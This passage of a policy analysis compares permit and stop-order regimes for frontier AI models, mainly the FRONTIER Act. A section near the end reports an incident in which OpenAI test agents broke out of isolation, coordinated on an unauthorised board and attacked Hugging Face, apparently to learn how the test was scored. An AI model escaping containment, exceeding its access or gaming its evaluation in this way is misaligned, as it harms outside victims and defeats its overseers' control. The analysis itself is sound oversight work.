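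The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. Tom's Guide reports that companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and approval before deploying them. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes pausing advanced development until the department is running and has written its rules. A delay in setting up the department would therefore hold up new models before any developer had applied for authorisation. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

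The bill permanently bans superintelligence, so no permit would be available for it. The definition includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale fit that definition, so there would be lawsuits over which models need a permit and which are banned.

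Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which described it as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time. The November elections improved its chances somewhat, but President Trump has resisted far milder federal oversight, and the bill would still need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

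### Delay, large firms and political favour

Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that permits would make developers wait far too long. Developers often release new models within months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Sexton, who supports vetting, concedes that agencies can be slow. For example, in June 2026 the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had been using for years.

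The aircraft figure is a poor forecast for AI, because the manufacturer is building and flight-testing the plane during much of that time. Salvador's agency would likewise work alongside the developer during training, leaving only the final tests for the end. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost of approval comes from the required experiments, not the agency's decision. A notify-and-halt law that required the same experiments would cost developers nearly as much. The extra delay from a permit is the time an application waits for an official. Congress can limit that wait with staff and deadlines, although the EPA's record with chemicals shows that deadlines achieve little without enough staff.

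Permits may also protect large firms from competition. For example, a hypothetical $20 million application cost would add 2% to a $1 billion project but 20% to a $100 million one. When the head of the leading company was asking for licences in 2023, some critics suspected that the motive was to limit competition. Supporters answer that a high threshold exempts small developers, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for any that it still covered. However, Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few firms, because a regulator can then keep track of them all. A government that wants many frontier developers may therefore have to accept a regulator that knows less about each.

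Those few firms could also gain influence over the regulator. A drug company behaves well partly because it will need approval for its next product, and an AI developer would have the same reason to stay on good terms with officials. Castro fears this would make companies compete for political favour. He suggests imagining Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon if the government could have delayed all of the company's new models.

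Soon afterwards the government did suspend two of them, without a permit law. Sexton sees that as a reason to legislate, because a statute could require evidence and equal treatment. His alternative of private auditors would keep the decision further from the White House, but the developers would pay them, and he admits that they could become rubber stamps. Neither regime is safe from political pressure. Under a permit law, an official can punish a company by leaving its application unread, which gives a court little to examine, so the law would need a right to sue over delay. Under a notify-and-halt law, an official who wants to punish a company has to issue an order and give reasons, but she can favour one by ignoring its notice, so the law would need a published record of what officials had reviewed.

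### Models from abroad

An American permit would not stop developers in other countries, and Castro expects that Americans would download their open-weight models anyway. American companies would bear the burden while determined attackers used other models. This objection is strong when a foreign open-weight model is about as capable as the one under review. If the American model is well ahead, holding it back keeps a new capability from attackers, at least until other developers catch up.

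Congress could require a permit for any model that a company offers in the United States, wherever the company trained it, as imported drugs need FDA approval. American and foreign companies would then face the same requirement when selling to American customers, though the permit would do little about free downloads. Sanders and Casar would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

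Requiring approval before release would set the United States back less in a race with China than requiring approval before training. A developer waiting to release a model could still improve it, and the government might use it for defence. But the company would lose sales while it waited, which would leave it less money for its next model. A pause in training like the one Sanders and Casar propose would directly slow American research.

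Castro would prefer to improve cybersecurity and give the government's testing centre more money for voluntary work with developers. Attackers already exploit unpatched software without advanced AI, he says, so suppressing models would not fix the software. More secure software would make many models less dangerous and deserves support under any regime. But it would not help against a model that assists with pathogens, and repairing old infrastructure takes years. Voluntary testing also lasts only as long as developers agree to it. Castro also compares AI models with speech, which raises the constitutional problem that Freedman poses for any permit.

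### Licensing the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan object to regulating models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they propose regulating the companies that do the most advanced work, which could be identified by a measure such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that the computing power used in training has become a worse guide to capability, partly because developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer during use. Many dangers also arise from how a company behaves, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally.

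The summer's incidents support regulating companies according to their spending, since such a rule could have covered the testing that went wrong, whether or not the company planned a release. It would also avoid arguments about whether an update has created a new model. But spending is an imperfect measure too, because a small company could remove the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model while spending far too little to fall under the rule.

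A company-level rule could involve a permit. The agency would approve the developer's security and testing procedures, and the developer could then release models without applying each time. An official's failure to respond would matter only when a company applied for or renewed its licence, so there would be much less delay. However, the agency could no longer stop a particular model before release, and officials might never withdraw the licence of a company with hundreds of millions of users because the penalty would be so severe. Congress could address this by licensing the company and also requiring notice of each major model, with a power to halt it. The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework already included company licensing.

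### What the public has told pollsters

Polls have found majorities in favour of something like a permit, but the size of the majority depends a good deal on the question.

| Date and country | Pollster | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023, US | Monmouth University | Should a federal agency regulate AI in the way the FDA approves drugs and medical devices? | 55% in favour, 41% against |
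| January 2025, Britain | YouGov for ControlAI | Should the law make developers prove that their systems are safe before release? | 87% in favour |
| April–May 2025, US | Gallup for the Special Competitive Studies Project | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% in favour |
| September–October 2025, US | Future of Life Institute | When, if ever, should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% said only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

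Monmouth's question was the closest to a permit regime, and it produced the smallest majority. Most people had little experience of chatbots then, so support may have changed since. The word "federal" may have put off some people who wanted safety checks but distrusted Washington.

The British question mentions a benefit but no drawback, and few people will say that a company should be free to release something it can't show to be safe. ControlAI, which paid for the poll, campaigns for tighter limits on AI, as does the Future of Life Institute. Gallup's question is fairer because it mentions slower development as a possible downside, but someone could support safety rules without wanting an official to approve each model.

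None of the four questions offered people a notify-and-halt regime as an alternative. To find out which regime people prefer, a pollster could ask whether a developer should be allowed to release a model if the government has had a month to examine it and has not objected. If the pollster first told half the respondents that the agency had been too busy to examine the model, their answers might well differ from those of the other half.

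## How a stop-order power for AI models can be built

A notify-and-halt law depends on its power to halt. Legislators have to decide how dangerous a model must be before anyone can stop it, who judges whether a model meets that threshold, what evidence they need, and how long a halt can last. The most detailed answers before Congress are in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026.

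### What officials learn before release

Section 4 of the bill requires a developer to publish a report on a new model by the day of release, with no waiting period. The report gives the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments the developer made under its safety framework. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must send the full version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post.

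A developer needs a safety framework only if it is "large", meaning it has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would still have to publish a report, but the report might contain no risk assessment.

### What the Secretary has to find

The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

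- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The bill excludes information that people can already get from sources other than foundation models. A developer therefore probably couldn't defend its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers. Anthropic made that one of its main arguments in June.

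The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to be near, but the harm itself may not have to be. On that reading, a model that could help someone build a weapon next year qualifies today. A developer would answer that Congress must have meant "imminent" to narrow the power. Congress could prevent the dispute by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

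The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant test methods, staff must apply them first and attach the results. This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any methods, so the bill would be better if it required publication. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need their agreement.

### From the first order to renewal

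The Secretary can act before completing that finding by issuing a *provisional order*, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the danger is too imminent, the Secretary can skip these steps but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so the 90 minutes that Anthropic said it received in June might be enough.

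The table shows the slowest lawful timetable when the developer asks for a hearing.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the decision after a request on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order replaces it |
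| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 225 | A full 90-day renewal from day 135 lapses |

A developer can shorten this by requesting a hearing sooner. If it does so on day 1, the decision is due by day 31 and the provisional order lapses by day 38, seven days after the decision. If it makes no request, the Secretary can issue a final order from day 11.

The Secretary can lose the power to stop a model by deciding late. Once a developer has requested a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order only after deciding the case and while the provisional order is still in force. A decision on day 46 is therefore too late. A second provisional order would require materially different facts, so a delay by the hearing officer could allow the model back on sale.

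Once an order is issued, however, delay hurts the developer. The developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days, but the order stays in force if no answer comes. The order also covers any model made by modifying the original, so a developer that has retrained its model to remove the fault needs the Secretary's agreement to release it or has to wait for the order to expire, much like a drug company whose trial is on hold.

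Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse on day 45, no court might ever review whether the evidence justified it, and the developer would have lost most of the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays ahead. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for ruling. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, so the judge decides whether the Secretary acted reasonably rather than whether the model is dangerous.

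### Who has to obey

An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. A cloud company that ran the model for the developer would have to stop. The order also covers new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, but it would not bind an unconnected rival that had trained one.

Breaking an order can cost $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company with $40 billion in annual sales takes in about $110 million a day, so one such fine a day would not deter it if most of that income came from the suspended model. The bill's other penalties are stronger deterrents. A court must order compliance once the government shows a violation, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs others to, faces up to ten years in prison.

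Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An action taken any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. With this clause, Congress would try to prevent another order like the one against Fable 5. But the clause applies only to actions based "in whole or in substantial part" on that kind of risk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter in June cited the danger that foreign military intelligence users would obtain the models. A future official could give the same reason and argue that the clause doesn't apply. Congress could close this gap by covering any restriction based on what a model can do, with listed exceptions.

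### Other versions of the power

Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill that would give a judge the final decision on suspending a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, the Commerce Department could ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The harm thresholds match those in the FRONTIER Act. The draft covers only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, so it apparently leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons.

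Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft also seems narrower than the framework Anthropic published in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes that framework as a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed the tests. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents the framework's proposals.

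Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan reported that the bill would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators disagreed about who should run the tests. They also considered letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would have required developers to produce evidence, even if the government still had to justify a block.

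OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes mandatory testing without a power to halt release. The Commerce Department's testing centre would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards. The developer would then decide whether to release the model and would publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

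| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Required before release | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Report by the day of release | House bill, 11 co-sponsors |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Risk tests | Private draft |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Government, subject to court challenge | Tests, with the tester in dispute | Stalled in September |
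| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | Government evaluation with a deadline | Company proposal |

Another bill would reportedly create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. This would give the board time to find a danger, but the system would be a notify-and-halt regime only if the board or another agency could also block the release.

### Prospects after the midterm elections

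None of these proposals had become law by December. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal as still an early, private draft at the start of November.

The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said his committee could not act until the session after the election. Democrats will take over the Senate in January, so Cruz will lose the committee chair and Thune will no longer be majority leader. Neither will then control when a bill moves.

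OpenAI became more open to binding rules after publishing its blueprint. Lehane (2026), writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He expected OpenAI to support legislation that materially raised safety standards, but he didn't propose giving an official the power to order a halt.

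President Trump could still veto a bill, and the Associated Press (AP) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed whether a federal law should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override some state rules. But Nat Purser, whose organisation supports mandatory audits, told the AP she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. A power to halt probably has a better chance of passing than a permit, because Republicans helped write the House bill and took part in the Senate talks, and Anthropic has asked for some version of the power.

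### Imminent danger or serious danger

An emergency power lets an official close a business before a court has tested the evidence. Supporters of a narrow trigger want to limit that power to emergencies. If a "serious" risk were enough, an official could find one in almost any capable model, and a company that had quarrelled with the government would have good reason to worry.

But an AI model may give no sign that it is about to cause harm. A model that can help with a pathogen is just as dangerous before anyone asks for that help. A regulator that waits for evidence of an attacker may learn of one too late, and for open-weight models, any evidence from actual use arrives after copies have spread. Action under the AI Kill Switch Act might come even later. Crowell & Moring describe its shutdown power as applying when systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, although Asianet Newsable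 reported that being capable of catastrophic harm would be enough.

The two positions are compatible if the law has two triggers. The law could require an imminent danger for the Secretary to act without notice, but only a serious one for the Secretary to act after a hearing. The FRONTIER Act uses the same trigger for both kinds of order.

### An agency or a judge

The Secretary can act within hours and, if Congress funds them, has specialists, while a judge has no staff who can test a model. The government may also hold intelligence that it doesn't want to describe in a courtroom. However, the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to show the developer everything the order relied on, and it states no exception for secrets.

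A judge is harder to pressure and has no stake in the dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary issues the provisional order, appoints the hearing officer, and then decides whether to make the order final. Anthropic's draft avoids this and would also come closer to the rule in *Freedman v. Maryland*, under which a censor who wants to suppress a film must go to court promptly. The FRONTIER Act instead leaves the developer to sue, after as long as 45 days.

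Federal judges can issue emergency orders on the day someone asks, which makes speed a weaker reason to give the stop-order power to the Secretary. An order issued without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days. Congress could let the Secretary halt a model for the same 14 days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The government could then respond overnight to a newly discovered danger, but to extend the halt it would have to prepare evidence for someone outside the administration within two weeks.

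### How much proof

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If a court adopted that meaning, the Secretary could halt a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous, which the ordinary civil standard would not allow.

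A low standard makes sense for a short order, because the regulator needs time to run tests and a mistaken order delays the developer by only a few weeks. It is harder to defend for a final order, which lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed repeatedly by the Secretary. Officials should also have test results by then. The FRONTIER Act sets no higher standard for the final finding, so a Secretary could base that finding on the evidence from day 0 alone.

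For a final order, Congress could require the Secretary to show, by the ordinary civil standard, that the model carries a serious risk. A 30% chance of catastrophe would surely meet that test.

### How long to wait before release

The FRONTIER Act has no waiting period, so developers lose no time when a model is safe, and the government doesn't have to promise reviews it can't carry out. But the Secretary can halt a model only after the public has it, unless someone warns the Secretary earlier.

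The right length for a window depends on how long evaluations take. Suppose half of all evaluations take 20 days, 30% take 35 and 20% take 50. A 30-day window would cover half of them, and a 45-day window would cover 80%. If the law set 30 days and let the regulator add 15 by giving a reason, it would also cover 80%, but the average wait would fall from 45 days to 37.5. Any proposal with a fixed window could adopt this.

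Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, recommends something similar for OpenAI's blueprint. She objects that a developer can release its model if the evaluator misses the deadline, which makes a mandatory evaluation weakest when the evaluator is busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead. Without a limit, an understaffed regulator would use the extension for every model. Khan also notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government staff could evaluate their models directly, without waiting for a private assessment industry to develop.

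### Whether orders should expire

Lutnick's June order applied "until further notice". An order that expires instead forces officials to re-examine the evidence, and the developer doesn't have to prove that the danger has passed. It also reduces the risk that a temporary measure becomes permanent because nobody wants responsibility for ending it.

The opposing argument is that a model doesn't become safer with time. If the developer has changed nothing and an official misses the deadline on day 135, the order lapses while the danger that justified it remains. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by allowing any number of renewals, each with a new finding.

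To renew an order, however, the Secretary must find that the deployment "presents" an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer might argue that a model nobody can use presents none. The clause on lifting an order avoids this problem because its test is the risk there would be if the order ended. Congress should use the same test for renewals.

Congress could also let a judge extend an expiring order for a few days if the hearing officer misses the deadline. A dangerous model then wouldn't be released just because the officer was slow, and the government would still have to explain the delay.

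### Stopping part of a model

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict a model for particular people, purposes or means of access, or until the developer adds a specified safeguard. Heron's developer could block questions about power grid controllers and leave everything else available. Users would lose much less than under a full halt, so the Secretary could act on weaker evidence.

A partial order works only if the developer can apply it. Anthropic couldn't apply the June order to foreigners alone, so it shut out everyone. Filters also block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and an attacker may find a way past a new filter. A Secretary who chooses a partial order should therefore require the developer to test the restriction, and should be able to order a full suspension if it fails.

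There is also a political risk that an official who would hesitate to shut down a popular model might freely impose conditions on it, and the government could end up redesigning products one order at a time. Published reasons would help, but the bill requires publication only for final orders, renewals and the lifting of orders, not for provisional ones.

### When evaluators must report

The FRONTIER Act requires "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to retain a licensed evaluator. The evaluator must warn the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, the 72 hours would start when the evaluator completed its assessment, according to CNA. An evaluator that saw a serious danger in the first week of a two-month review could lawfully wait until the end of the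 review to report it.

Without a duty to report, an evaluator that the developer pays has an obvious reason to keep quiet. The main drawback of the duty is that engineers may be less candid with an evaluator if a remark could lead to a suspension. Evaluators may also report too much. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected and it hadn't warned of the problem. Since it is also immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, its safest course is to refer any doubtful case.

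Some false alarms are acceptable if the Secretary's staff can check them quickly. Suppose evaluators make ten referrals a year and only two are justified. Ten short investigations would do far less harm than missing either justified referral, as long as the Secretary doesn't suspend a model because of a referral alone.

The larger problem is that for perhaps the first 18 months, the Secretary could halt a model but no evaluator would have a duty to report one. The Secretary's emergency power has no delay, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have up to a year after the first evaluator with capacity received its licence.

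### A hosted model

The three invented cases below test the FRONTIER Act on different forms of release. In the first, a very large developer releases Heron as a hosted model and publishes its report on day 0. Its evaluator finds the power grid fault on day 10 and tells the Secretary on day 13. The developer gets two days' notice and can't fix the fault in that time, so the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 15.

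The developer finishes retraining on day 40 and asks the Secretary to lift the order. If the Secretary takes the full 14 days, the corrected Heron returns on day 54, six days before the provisional order would have lapsed. Attackers had 15 days to use the fault. A partial order that blocked only requests about industrial control systems would have let most customers keep access throughout.

If a smaller company had built Heron, the order might never have come. Such a company needs no licensed evaluator, and though it would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, that term covers only stolen model weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases the risk. It doesn't cover a newly discovered jailbreak that nobody has exploited. Adding such jailbreaks would be a simple improvement, as long as the duty covered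 only those that expose a catastrophic capability.

### An open-weight model

In the second case, a developer publishes the weights of a model called Kestrel together with its report. Three days later, researchers show that anyone can remove its safeguards in an afternoon, and that the model then gives novices substantial help with a pathogen. The Secretary serves an order without notice on day 4.

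The developer takes down the page, but 50,000 people already have copies. The order covers modified versions of Kestrel but binds only the developer and those acting with it, so a stranger who runs a copy at home does not violate it. The public is hardly safer, even though the Secretary found the danger within days and used every power available.

The Secretary could have stopped Kestrel earlier, because the power extends to development and internal use. An order before day 0 could have allowed hosted access and forbidden only publication of the weights. But the Secretary would have needed a warning, which an evaluator might have given if the developer was very large. A smaller developer could have published everything before any official had heard of the model.

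A waiting period that applied only to published weights would fix most of this. If Kestrel's developer had to file its report 45 days before publishing the weights, researchers working for the government could look for the weakness while nobody else had a copy. The developer could offer Kestrel as a hosted service in the meantime.

Lehane warns against turning frontier safety policy into "open-weights policy by another name". He points out that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. Congress could address much of that concern by applying the waiting period only to models above a high capability threshold. The free-speech problem would remain, so the law should give the government a short deadline and make it go to court to block publication past that deadline.

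### A model used only inside the company

In the third case, a developer releases nothing. It runs AI agents in a cybersecurity test on its own machines and sends the government a quarterly summary of the risks from its internal use of AI. The events of July 2026 show how this might work.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in such a test broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI determined that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

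Section 8 covers development and internal use, so the Secretary would have had the power to act, but would have had difficulty finding out in time. A developer must report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If OpenAI first had good reason to believe this on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the intrusion ended. The quarterly summary wouldn't have helped either unless OpenAI had already seen the weakness in its test environment.

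It is also unclear whether the Secretary could have met the bill's trigger. The agents' conduct fits, since they had evaded control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But the Secretary would also have had to show a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts noted in November that none of the incidents the laboratories had disclosed had caused harm on that scale. The government could reply that 700 agents capable of breaking into one company could have broken into a hospital network or a bank. A judge might find that argument persuasive or speculative. A trigger based on serious risk would have made an order much easier to defend.

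A sensible order would have been narrow. It could have suspended that kind of test until an outside expert had checked the isolation, while OpenAI kept serving its customers. Anthropic's draft would allow internal use to be suspended too, but only after the Commerce Department took its evidence to a judge.

OpenAI's June blueprint would have done less. It proposes incident reports for deployed models and mandatory evaluation before public release. It also recommends independent assessments that would cover internal use, but only periodically. By September the company had gone further. Lehane wrote that if a model under development or evaluation gets past an organisation's security without authorisation and accesses, alters or destroys what that security protects, the developer should promptly notify the organisation in writing.

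That duty would help a victim only after the developer had noticed the problem. To prevent the next intrusion, someone outside the company would have to check the test environment before the agents start work. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators could do this, since their assessments must cover internal use. However, the bill doesn't require them to approve any particular test. Congress could require notice of the most dangerous experiments and give the evaluator a few days to inspect the containment before they begin.

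The exclusivity clause could hinder federal investigators during an attack. If AI agents were still breaking into computers, investigators might want to immediately seize the servers running them. The developer could argue that a seizure restricts its use of the model because of a catastrophic risk, and the clause lets only the Secretary of Commerce impose such a restriction. A court would probably treat a criminal investigation as a separate matter, but Congress should write that exception into the bill.
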